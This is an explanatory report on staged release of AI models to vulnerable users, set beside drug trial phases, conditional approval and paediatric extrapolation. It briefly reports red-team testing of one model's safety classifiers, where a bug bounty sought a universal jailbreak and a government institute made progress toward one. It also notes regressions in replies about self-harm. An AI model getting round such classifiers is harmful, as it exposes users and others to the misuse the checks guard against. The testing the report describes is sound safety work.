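# Opening AI systems in stages to more vulnerable users

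## What staged access means and how AI companies practise it

Staged access means giving a new AI system to a few people first and to everyone else later. AI companies have done this in some form since 2019, mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first users tend to be security specialists, researchers or business customers. The general public gets access last, and it includes children, people in the middle of a psychotic episode and people with dementia.

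Staged expansion is a stricter version of the same idea. A company opens a system to one group of users at a time and needs evidence from each group before it admits the next. Drug regulators have required something similar for decades. Many releases that AI companies call phased or gradual don't meet this standard, because their later steps depend on a schedule, pricing or available computing power rather than on evidence from earlier users.

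A vulnerable user is someone whom a system is more likely to harm than it is the average user, or whom it would harm worse, because of age, illness, disability or circumstances. Children have had little practice at doubting a confident answer. A person with a psychiatric illness may bring a delusion or a plan for suicide into the conversation, where a careless reply that would merely annoy someone else can do real damage. Older people with cognitive decline may forget a warning they read ten minutes ago, or miss a mistake about medication that they would once have caught. People with little education, or little command of the language they are typing in, have trouble checking an answer. They may also get a worse answer to begin with: in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company notes that the quality of the output varies by language. (A system card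 is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model.)

These groups overlap, and people move in and out of them. An adult who is coping well may become vulnerable within weeks, for example after a bereavement.

### Two reasons to start small

Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses the system to harm other people, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers. User-harm risk is the risk that the system harms the person using it. Either is a reason to widen access slowly, but they call for different first users.

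A company worried about misuse needs to know who its users are and what they intend. It will start with vetted experts, ideally people who can use a dangerous capability for defence. If the company is worried about harm to the users themselves, their intentions hardly matter. It wants first users who can withstand a bad answer and who will notice and report it, which probably means healthy adults who know they are trying something unproven. It would then gradually open access to more vulnerable people.

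The same people might serve both purposes at the first step, since a security engineer at a bank is probably a fairly robust adult. But a release to security engineers yields almost no evidence about user harm. Someone scanning code for flaws does not tell the model about their divorce, or ask it whether the neighbours are sending them messages through the television. The company is also watching for attacks and for legitimate requests that its filters block by mistake, so it would be unlikely to notice a user slowly becoming dependent on the model. Some general faults, such as invented facts, will show up with any users. Making the expert group ten times larger would not help much in finding the rest, because it would still include no lonely fourteen-year-olds.

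### GPT-2

The phrase "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, a program from OpenAI that continued text a user typed in. OpenAI published the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It staged the release by model size rather than by group of users. Anyone could download each version once it came out, although a few outside research groups got the larger versions early.

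OpenAI said it worried about misuse of GPT-2, including fake news, impersonation and spam. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what it had or what text on demand would do to the world. In thezvi's view, the worry was reasonable at the time, though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

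The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had no separate stage for vulnerable users, and they hardly needed one then. Running GPT-2 usually required some programming, and it was not built for conversation, so few people would have turned to it for comfort.

### Claude Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic staged its spring 2026 releases by user group. It opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure the model would not damage internal systems. In testing, the model on its own found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave these abilities as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing severe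 risks, had not required the decision.

On 7 April Anthropic announced access for outside partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its tests of ordinary conversation, including those on user wellbeing, were "less relevant" because so few people would use the model. It ran them anyway and put the results in an appendix. Treating those tests as less relevant was sensible for some 50 organisations looking for bugs, but it also means the early stage had little to do with how the model might affect a distressed teenager.

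Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Healthcare was one of the industries added because attackers have reason to target its software, and the expansion did not involve patients talking to the model.

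*Proposal*, an online post from 2026, argues for making an arrangement like this permanent through a "Glasswing Standard", under which organisations with early access would regularly publish whether they think a new model is safe yet. A commenter replied that the Glasswing partners had been using the model's known capabilities and were never meant to evaluate or approve it. Anthropic's terms seem to support the commenter. If the partners did start publishing such reports, their security teams would write them, and they would presumably cover security.

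On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would have to wait for safeguards against cyber misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, it judged its new safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which stayed restricted to Glasswing partners. The difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers, which are AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

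The safety evidence in the announcement is mainly about whether users can get around those classifiers. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also scheduled Fable 5 to be included in paid plans until 22 June and to cost extra after that, but this was because of computing capacity. Anthropic did not mention minors or mental health in the announcement.

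Anthropic did cover them in the longer document it released the same day, the *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The company disclosed "some regressions" in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It wrote that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely dealt with the problems, and that it was working on them in training for future models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an app's operator puts ahead of every conversation, so the fix does not automatically reach people who use other companies' apps built on Fable 5. Anthropic opened the model to those companies on the same day. It found these faults through in-house tests, and two months of use by Glasswing partners could hardly have revealed them. When Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos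 5.1, it described the results on the set of tests that includes user wellbeing as mixed compared with Mythos 5, and again found that the claude.ai system prompt helped.

Anthropic withdrew access once, suspending both models on 12 June after the US government issued an export control directive. The government acted on national security grounds, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Vulnerable users had no separate stage between April and June and gained access with everyone else on 9 June.

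### GPT-5.6

OpenAI took about six weeks to extend GPT-5.6 from customers cleared by the US government to everyday chat on free accounts. The family has three models, Sol (the strongest), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). On 26 June OpenAI opened them to a small group of trusted partners through its coding tool, Codex, and its API, which lets other companies' software use the models.

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with limited access at the government's request, but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them. Roytburg and Nolan describe a procedure in which OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback. They also report that critics complain the system is informal, with no published criteria and no appeal.

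OpenAI said it hoped to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their normal work done. These are useful questions, but neither concerns harm to the user.

General release followed on 9 July. Customers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got Sol in the ordinary chat window. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), people on the Free and Go plans got Terra the same day, but only in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, which is for longer office tasks.

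By then OpenAI had some evidence about ordinary conversation from a simulation described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to count the replies that broke the company's rules. The forecast share of unacceptable replies on mental health fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%, while the share with forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%.

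This is a decent method, partly because it starts from real conversations. But the figures are averages across all users whose privacy settings allow the analysis. If two replies in 10,000 are bad, they probably go almost entirely to people who were already talking about their mental health, so the average understates the risk to them. The method also replaces only a single reply, so it cannot show what happens to someone who talks to the new model every night for a month.

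Free users got Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, in the ordinary chat window in August. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, OpenAI announced that a new version of Luna would become the default for Free and Go accounts that week. It put ChatGPT's users at 1 billion a week. In July, OpenAI had not listed Luna for the ordinary chat window, so the least selected group of users was also the first to get it for everyday chat, leaving aside any earlier online experiments. The same accounts were due to get unlimited text chats a week later. That raised their possible exposure, meaning how much of the product a person receives, at almost the same time as the model changed. If harm had then gone up, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

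The August step did come with evidence about minors. The new system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes the company's first tests dedicated to users under 18, which used some of its most challenging examples from real use. On eating disorders, Luna scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for the latest version of the model it replaced. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.73. On emotional reliance, the two models scored about the same.

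The results were less reassuring in another set of tests, which used long conversations with simulated users. On self-harm, Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. About 10% of Sol's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with about 3% of the older model's. Luna scored 0.911. The test cases were deliberately hard, and OpenAI had seen no increase in bad replies during online experiments. It committed to investigating the disparity after launch, whereas under staged expansion the investigation would have come before launch.

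Even in August, minors did not have a separate stage. OpenAI trained the models to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes to be under 18 and added other protections for them, but it introduced these in the same release that widened access for everyone. The company did not report separate results for any other vulnerable group, such as people with dementia or poor reading, who were included among the billion users.

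### What companies might do instead

There are four main positions on how access ought to widen, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

- A company should have to show that a system is safe enough for each new group before it lets that group in.
- A company should open the system widely and give vulnerable users protections fitted to them, which is roughly what OpenAI did in August 2026.
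- Minors should stay out altogether, whatever the rules for adults.
- Vulnerable people should take part in testing early and under supervision, because otherwise nobody finds out how the system affects them until it is already on general release.

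## Trial phases and conditional approval of medicines

A drug company needs a regulator's permission to test a new drug in people, and again to sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes both decisions. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses applications to sell most new kinds of drug, and the European Commission issues the decision. The company runs trials in three phases between the two permissions, and often has to run more once the drug is on sale.

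### Phases I to IV

Before the first trial, the company sends the FDA its animal data, details of how it makes the drug and a plan of the study. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if for example the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the material written for them is misleading. FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's outline of clinical research, describes holds as rare and gives typical figures for each phase:

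| Phase | Who takes part | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific population? | About 25–30% |
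| IV | Several thousand patients | After approval | What harms appear in wider use? | |

If those shares hold, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I get past Phase III.

Phase I usually starts with healthy adults, who are more likely to withstand a bad reaction and have no illness whose symptoms researchers could mistake for side effects. Cancer drugs are an exception. Many are too toxic to give to people who have nothing to gain, so researchers test them from the start on patients with the cancer in question. How early a person can take part in testing therefore depends on how much the drug might help them, as well as on their health.

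There is no fixed pass mark between phases. The company looks at the results, decides whether the drug is worth more money, and sends the FDA the plan for the next trial, along with reports of serious side effects. The requirement is firmer before the company applies to sell the drug, when it must have adequate data from two large controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment.

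The company also decides, within limits, who can take part. Trials in adults commonly exclude pregnant women, people with serious kidney or liver disease, and people whose other medicines might interact with the new one. Many trials have also excluded the very old. (Children come under separate rules, including paediatric plans that companies agree with regulators.) These exclusions protect people and make the results easier to interpret, because fewer other conditions and medicines affect them. But patients who eventually take the drug are often sicker than the trial participants.

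Even 3,000 participants are too few to detect a rare harm reliably. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of people observed.) The limit is much higher for a small subgroup. If 60 of the 3,000 are over 80 and none of those 60 suffers the side effect, the rate among people over 80 could still be as high as 1 in 20.

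### Monitoring committees and stopping rules

In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. That prevents bias, but it also means they could miss a pattern of harm. A data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results during the trial and advises the sponsor, usually the drug company, to continue, change or stop it. Often only the committee can see how patients getting the drug compare with those who aren't.

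A trial's sponsor appoints the data monitoring committee and pays its members. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that members have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also recommends a written charter, ideally in place before the first patient enrols, that sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see and which analyses it will run. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which some patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness, and considers the participation of a vulnerable population a further reason to have one.

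A committee may recommend stopping a trial because the drug is doing harm, because it is clearly working, or because the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that it works. The criteria for the last two should be fixed in advance, because repeated checking makes false results more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false positive has about a 14% chance of producing at least one if the committee applies it five times as the data accumulate. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit. It seems right to copy this in any stopping rule meant to protect users.

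If the harm is concentrated in one subgroup, the committee can recommend that the trial continue but stop enrolling people from that subgroup. It can also suggest a lower dose or a warning to participants.

Some harms are much easier to attribute to a drug than others. A single case of a rare blood disorder may be enough to make researchers suspect the drug. But heart attacks are common among older people whether or not they take a new drug, so researchers have to compare the rates in people who take it and people who don't. Suicides among chatbot users are similarly hard to attribute to the chatbot, since people who have never used one also die by suicide.

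The committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. The FDA asks sponsors to report every recommendation related to safety, which makes it harder to ignore one quietly.

### Conditional approval in the EU

The ordinary route can take the better part of a decade, and some patients would die waiting. Since 2006 the EU has therefore offered a conditional marketing authorisation, which lets a company sell a drug before the evidence is complete. The drug must be for a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease, for a public health emergency, or for a rare disease under the EU's "orphan" scheme. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years, lists four criteria, all of which the drug must meet:

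- Its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
- The company is likely to be able to provide comprehensive clinical data.
- It meets an unmet medical need, meaning that there is no satisfactory authorised treatment or that the drug would be a major advance on the existing ones.
- The benefit to public health of having it immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data.

Conditional approval deals with incomplete evidence, and none of these criteria is about vulnerable groups as such. It often gives access first to people who are very ill, who would probably come late under staged expansion. One drug on this route, selumetinib, treats children as young as three with tumours caused by a genetic condition. A general-purpose chatbot would probably have difficulty meeting the third criterion, at least for the many users who have good alternatives.

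The authorisation lasts one year. Under a regulation from the European Commission (2006), the company should apply for renewal six months before it expires. The company must also complete legally binding "specific obligations", which are nearly always clinical studies with deadlines. Each year the company reports its progress and the EMA reassesses the drug. If the studies confirm that the benefits outweigh the risks, the company can get a standard authorisation. If they don't, the Commission can narrow the approved use, refuse to renew the authorisation or revoke it.

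OpenAI promised to look into GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm scores after launch. Under a conditional authorisation, that promise would have had a published deadline, and the company's permission to offer the model would have expired unless a regulator renewed it.

The EMA turns down some applications for conditional authorisation. In the first ten years, 30 drugs got one and 22 failed to. In 19 of the 22 failures, the EMA's committee concluded that the drug did not meet even the first criterion.

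### Accelerated approval in the US

The American equivalent is accelerated approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, describe it as a route for drugs that treat an unmet medical need and improve a surrogate measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. A surrogate, such as tumour size, can be measured sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as survival. The company must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether the drug benefits patients.

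Many drugs on the European route also rely on surrogate endpoints. The bigger difference is that a European conditional authorisation expires after a year unless it is renewed, while an American accelerated approval stays in force until the FDA or the company acts to end it. For a long time, the FDA's procedure for withdrawing a drug against the company's wishes was slow.

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes let the agency withdraw such approvals more quickly "when appropriate" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Most of the available figures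 are for drugs approved before the reform, so it is too early to judge the reform by them.

### How often the evidence arrived

Three reviews followed drugs after early approval: the EMA's own, one by Liu and colleagues, and *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026).

| | EU, all drugs, 2006–2016 | EU, cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | US, cancer drugs, 2013–2017 |
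|---|---|---|---|
| Early approvals | 30 | 26 | 46 |
| Converted to full approval | 11 | 10 | 29 |
| Still waiting | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| Withdrawn | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Followed until | June 2016 | March 2025 | More than 5 years after approval |

The conversion rates are not directly comparable, because some of the European drugs had been on sale for only a year or two when the count ended. The two withdrawals in the first column were flu vaccines that companies withdrew for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked any conditional authorisations in ten years.

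The 11 conversions in the EMA's review took 4.0 years on average, ranging from six months to just over seven years. For the later cancer drugs, Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimate a median of 4.46 years until either conversion or withdrawal. Much of this wait was planned. The median deadline for the last required study was almost four years after approval, and for nine of the 26 drugs it was more than five.

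Delays accounted for some of the rest. In the EMA's review, companies got more time for 24 of 83 obligations, and 11 of those extensions were longer than a year. The EMA points out that companies usually met their deadlines and often submitted results early, but a study could count as on time even if its deadline had been extended. Companies most often blamed slow recruitment. Early approval can contribute to that, since patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. The EMA extended one deadline for the lymphoma drug Adcetris by five years, partly because the drug was already approved, which made it harder to find patients for the study.

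A failed study does not always end a conditional authorisation either. Ataluren, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received one in 2014. In November 2016 the EMA's committee found that the company had carried out the required study but that the results did not confirm the drug's benefit, and it recommended another study. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the authorisation was still under discussion in June 2024. It also describes vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug whose approved use the EU narrowed after 11 years.

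The initial evidence was often limited. Of the 28 main studies for the 26 European cancer drugs, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients.

In US confirmatory trials, 20 of the 46 cancer drugs (43%) improved survival or quality of life, 19 did not, and 7 had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so at least nine got it without having shown either benefit. In a larger set of 48 conversions, Liu and colleagues found that 29 again relied on surrogate measures. Some of these drugs may well help patients in ways the trials did not capture. But patients in 2024 often knew little more about whether such a drug prolongs life than patients did when it was first approved.

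There is one more encouraging figure, though I would not lean on it heavily.

The American Association for Cancer Research's summary *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time the FDA took to withdraw drugs without a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period, while the time to convert accelerated approvals to regular ones rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Part of the fall in withdrawal time may come from the study's design, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by 2024.

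### Ocaliva

Ocaliva shows how long a drug can stay on sale while the evidence comes in. It treats primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease in which the immune system gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The standard drug, ursodeoxycholic acid, does not work for everyone. The FDA granted Ocaliva accelerated approval in May 2016 because it lowered the level of a liver enzyme in the blood. The EU followed with a conditional authorisation in December. Both regulators required a further trial of whether the drug prevented liver failure and death.

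The FDA issued safety warnings about Ocaliva well before it was clear whether the drug helped patients. In September 2017 it warned of serious liver injury in patients taking the wrong dose, and in 2018 it added its most prominent type of warning to the label. In 2021, after identifying 25 cases of serious liver injury, it told doctors not to give the drug to patients with advanced cirrhosis, according to epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025). Some patients with advanced cirrhosis kept taking it.

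The required trial found no benefit. EMA (2024) reported a hazard ratio of 1.01 for death, liver transplant or liver failure, meaning these occurred at practically the same rate with Ocaliva as with placebo, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.68 to 1.51). In June 2024 the EMA's committee recommended revoking the authorisation, and the Commission did so on 30 August. Five days later, the president of the EU's General Court suspended the decision. According to ADVANZ PHARMA (2024), the company that sold Ocaliva in Europe, the suspension ended in November and the revocation took effect.

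The FDA took longer. Its outside advisers voted 10 to 1 against the drug, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported, and in November 2024 the agency refused full approval. The accelerated approval remained in force, so Ocaliva stayed on sale. In December the agency published *Serious liver injury being observed in patients without cirrhosis taking Ocaliva* (2024), a safety notice about the patients for whom the drug was still supposed to be suitable. In the trial, 7 of 81 such patients on Ocaliva needed a liver transplant and another 4 died. Of the 68 on placebo, 1 needed a transplant and 1 died.

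These numbers are small, and the estimated increase in risk was very imprecise. The one placebo patient who needed a transplant had also switched to commercially sold Ocaliva and taken it for two years. Selling a drug early can also spoil its trial in this way, because switching blurs the comparison between the groups and can hide a benefit as easily as a harm.

Intercept, the manufacturer, withdrew Ocaliva from the US market in September 2025 at the FDA's request, more than nine years after approval. It still maintained that the evidence as a whole supported the drug. Patients had alternatives by then. MedCity News' *Long Regulatory Saga for Intercept Pharma Liver Drug Ends* notes that the FDA had granted accelerated approval to two other drugs for the disease in 2024.

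### The case for earlier access

Regulators reply that waiting also harms patients, especially those who have no other treatment. In its review, the EMA calls conditional authorisation an important tool for early access and says it brought drugs to market, on average, about four years before comprehensive data were available. A patient with a fatal cancer could die in those years waiting for a drug that works. In 2016, someone whose liver disease did not respond to ursodeoxycholic acid had good reason to want Ocaliva, even though the drug later failed its trial.

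Prescrire (2017), a French journal that reviews medicines, asked in response what therapeutic benefit patients had gained from those four years and what adverse effects they had suffered. The question is fair, because access to a drug that does not work doesn't help patients and may keep them from a better treatment. The American figures suggest that this happens often enough to matter.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that patients can get the drug. Spain's public health system took a median of 2.38 years to start paying for the 26 cancer drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied, and it still did not pay for four of them at the end of 2025.

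Maksimova and colleagues warn that stricter deadlines could remove effective drugs for rare diseases from the market before anyone has had time to prove that they work, because patients for trials are hard to find. Stricter deadlines could also push companies towards surrogate measures, which produce quicker but less certain results. Some patients will also believe that a drug has helped them even when the trial finds no benefit. When the EMA recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorisation, it allowed the company to keep supplying existing patients through special programmes.

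## How evidence from adults is extended to children

Most trials of a new drug enrol only adults, but once the drug is on sale, doctors can usually prescribe it to children too. Doctors call this off-label use because the drug's label does not cover it. For a long time it was the normal way to treat children. Before the US and the EU passed laws on this, over 80% of the drugs used in children had labels without adequate information on safe and effective use at that age, according to *Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making*. Doctors often had to work out a child's dose from the adult dose.

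In extrapolation, regulators use evidence from a reference population, usually adults, to reduce the number and size of the studies needed in a target population, in this case children. Some new studies are nearly always still necessary. Regulators chose this approach over requiring companies to repeat every adult trial in children, which would have put many children on placebos or unproven drugs to answer questions that the adult trials had largely settled. Some childhood diseases are also too rare to provide enough patients for repeat trials.

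### What the law allows and requires

*Regulatory strategies for rare diseases under current global regulatory statutes* describes two conditions that limit research on children in the US. Researchers should enrol children only if they cannot answer the question by studying adults, who can give informed consent. The risk must also be low or, if the child might benefit from the treatment, reasonable in relation to that benefit. US rules make a narrow exception for studies that carry slightly more than minimal risk and do not benefit the child, if they would yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. Parents give permission, and children who are old enough give their own agreement, or "assent".

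These limits largely rule out healthy children as Phase I volunteers and make some extrapolation from adults unavoidable. According to slides by Gotschlich for the FDA, a company needs evidence that a drug might directly benefit children before testing it on them, and that evidence usually comes from adults. Ideally, the studies in children then run alongside Phase III trials in adults.

Companies had little commercial reason to run such studies, since doctors were prescribing the drugs to children anyway. In 1997 Congress offered them six more months of protection from competitors, known as paediatric exclusivity, if they completed studies that the FDA had requested. The FDA issued a rule in 1998 to require studies, but a court struck it down in 2002. In the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, Congress gave the agency the power it had lacked. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA’s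 Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* traces this history.

Under the Act, a company that seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration must assess the product in children. The FDA can grant a deferral, which lets the company finish the children's studies after adults have the drug. It can also waive the requirement for some or all age groups, for example because children don't get the disease. Many cancer drugs used to get such waivers because children rarely get the common adult cancers. The law, as published on OpenJurist, now also applies to cancer drugs aimed at a molecular target that matters in a childhood cancer, so a drug for an adult tumour may need studies in children with a different tumour.

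Companies in the EU have had a similar duty since 2007. An application to sell a new drug, or to add a new use, must include a paediatric investigation plan unless the company has a waiver, according to *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* The company is supposed to submit the plan around the time it finishes the first adult studies of how the body handles the drug. EU regulators can also defer the paediatric studies. Of 246 new medicines authorised in the EU between 2010 and 2014, 122 had plans, which covered 326 trials with places for 51,324 children, according to *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials*.

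A deferral lets adults use a drug without waiting for the children's studies. Those studies then often recruit while the drug is already on sale. This can slow them down, as it does the trials required after an early approval.

### The ICH E11A guideline

The current international standard for extrapolation is E11A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules. The ICH's regulators adopted it on 21 August 2024. The FDA issued the text as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) that December, and the EU version of the same text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), took effect in January 2025. The guideline is advice on how to satisfy the law and does not bind companies.

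Regulators used to ask whether a disease was similar enough in adults and children, and then sorted programmes into full, partial or no extrapolation. The ICH dropped those categories in E11A, which treats similarity as a continuum with no threshold. The company has to identify what is still uncertain and which study would resolve it. A programme can therefore rely heavily on adult data for one question and very little for another.

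The first step is the extrapolation concept, a review of everything known about how the two populations compare. It covers three subjects:

- The disease. Reviewers compare its causes, diagnosis, subtypes and course, including what happens without treatment.
- The drug's pharmacology. They compare how adults and children absorb, distribute, break down and excrete the drug, which depends on body weight and on how mature the organs are.
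- The response to treatment. They ask whether the same amount of drug in the body has the same effect. If infants lack a receptor for their first six months, for instance, a drug that works only through that receptor will do nothing for them.

Evidence from adults can be extended to children even when a disease is only partly similar in the two groups. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, so extrapolating across heart failure as a whole would be a mistake. But heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar at both ages, so a company can extrapolate for that subgroup alone.

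The evidence for the concept can come from trials, animal studies, health records and published guidelines. The ICH wants companies to include negative and unpublished trials, and it generally does not accept expert opinion without an assessment of the evidence behind it.

Next, the company lists the gaps in knowledge. It may have to fill some before it can plan anything, while the extrapolation plan addresses others. The plan can use one or more of the following designs.

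| Study in children | What researchers do | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure matching | Find a dose that gives children the drug levels that work in adults | Strong evidence that both the disease and the response are similar |
| Biomarker study | Also check that the drug changes a biological measure linked to benefit | Drug levels alone leave doubt about efficacy |
| Single-arm trial | Give every child the drug and compare the result with a target set in advance | No suitable comparison treatment exists, or adult approval rested on the same design |
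| Externally controlled trial | Compare treated children with patients from outside the trial | Good data exist on comparable patients |
| Randomised trial | Assign children by chance to the drug or a comparator | Important doubts remain about whether the drug works in children |

Exposure matching saves the most effort. Exposure means how much drug reaches the body and for how long. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be time spent, features used and memory of past chats. Researchers choose a target range from the adult data, use a computer model to pick a starting dose, and take blood samples from a fairly small group of children. If the levels fall outside the range, they adjust the dose. Some children can fall outside the range even when the average is inside it, so the ICH suggests simulating what share would do so at each age and weight.

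Researchers in an exposure-matching study don't have to test whether the drug works in children, because that follows from the adult trials if the assumptions hold. The assumptions seem most likely to hold for infections, where the drug acts on the same microbe whatever the patient's age. The ICH also gives partial-onset seizures as an example.

At the other end of the range, a randomised trial in children can still be smaller than an adult one. The company might agree with regulators on a looser statistical standard, or "borrow" adult data through a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an estimate based on the adult results and updates it with the results in children. Statisticians express the amount of borrowing as an effective sample size. If the adult data have an effective sample size of 80 in a trial of 40 children, they count twice as much as the data from the children.

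Borrowing too much adult data would hide the difference that the trial is meant to find. The ICH therefore recommends choosing the method in advance, checking how the result changes with the amount borrowed, and always reporting a conventional analysis of the children's data alone. If the children's results differ from the adults', the company may have to borrow less. These rules are sensible for any analysis that combines data from a large, robust group with data from a small, vulnerable one.

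### Safety evidence

Regulators were slower to accept extrapolation of safety. They generally used to consider it unacceptable, and Yao (2020) of the FDA still wrote on a slide that neither safety nor dosing could be "fully extrapolated".

To infer that a drug will work in children, researchers need to know that it acts on a disease that both children and adults have. Safety is treated separately because a drug can cause side effects anywhere in the body, including in organs that are still developing. For example, corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, can slow growth in children who have not reached puberty and whose growth plates are still open. Even a trial with 100,000 adults would not reveal this, because adults have stopped growing.

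The ICH now allows companies to use adult safety data to decide how much more they need from children. Companies have to consider how long children will take the drug, whether children will reach the same drug levels as adults, whether they take other medicines that could make a side effect worse, and whether the drug has known effects that matter more at their age. Sometimes the safety data from the children's efficacy study will be enough. The ICH also discourages companies from arbitrarily picking how many children to collect safety data from.

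More data may be necessary in these cases:

- The drug is the first of a new class.
- It has known safety problems related to age.
- Adults had a serious side effect that would be especially important in children.
- The dose that helps is close to the dose that harms.

Growth and other slow effects may take years to appear, so the company may have to keep collecting data after approval.

*Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* suggests that trials with four to six children per age group could supplement adult data when a drug belongs to a well-studied class. It is more cautious about new classes and drugs with known toxicities in children, and notes that newborns' immature blood–brain barrier may let more of a drug into the brain. Six children can help establish a dose but reveal little about harm, because even if none of them has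 a particular reaction, the true rate could still be almost 40%. Nearly all the evidence of safety would come from adults and from older drugs in the same class.

### Adolescents in adult trials

The ICH strongly recommends including adolescents in the adult trial, or studying them in parallel, when the disease, the pharmacology and the response to treatment are similar enough in both groups. Adolescents can then get the drug sooner, and researchers don't have to recruit them later, when the drug is already available off-label.

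Adolescents and adults usually process drugs in much the same way, so a separate dosing study may be unnecessary. A light fourteen-year-old on a fixed adult dose will still reach a higher drug concentration than a heavier adult, but the difference may be acceptable if the drug has a wide safety margin.

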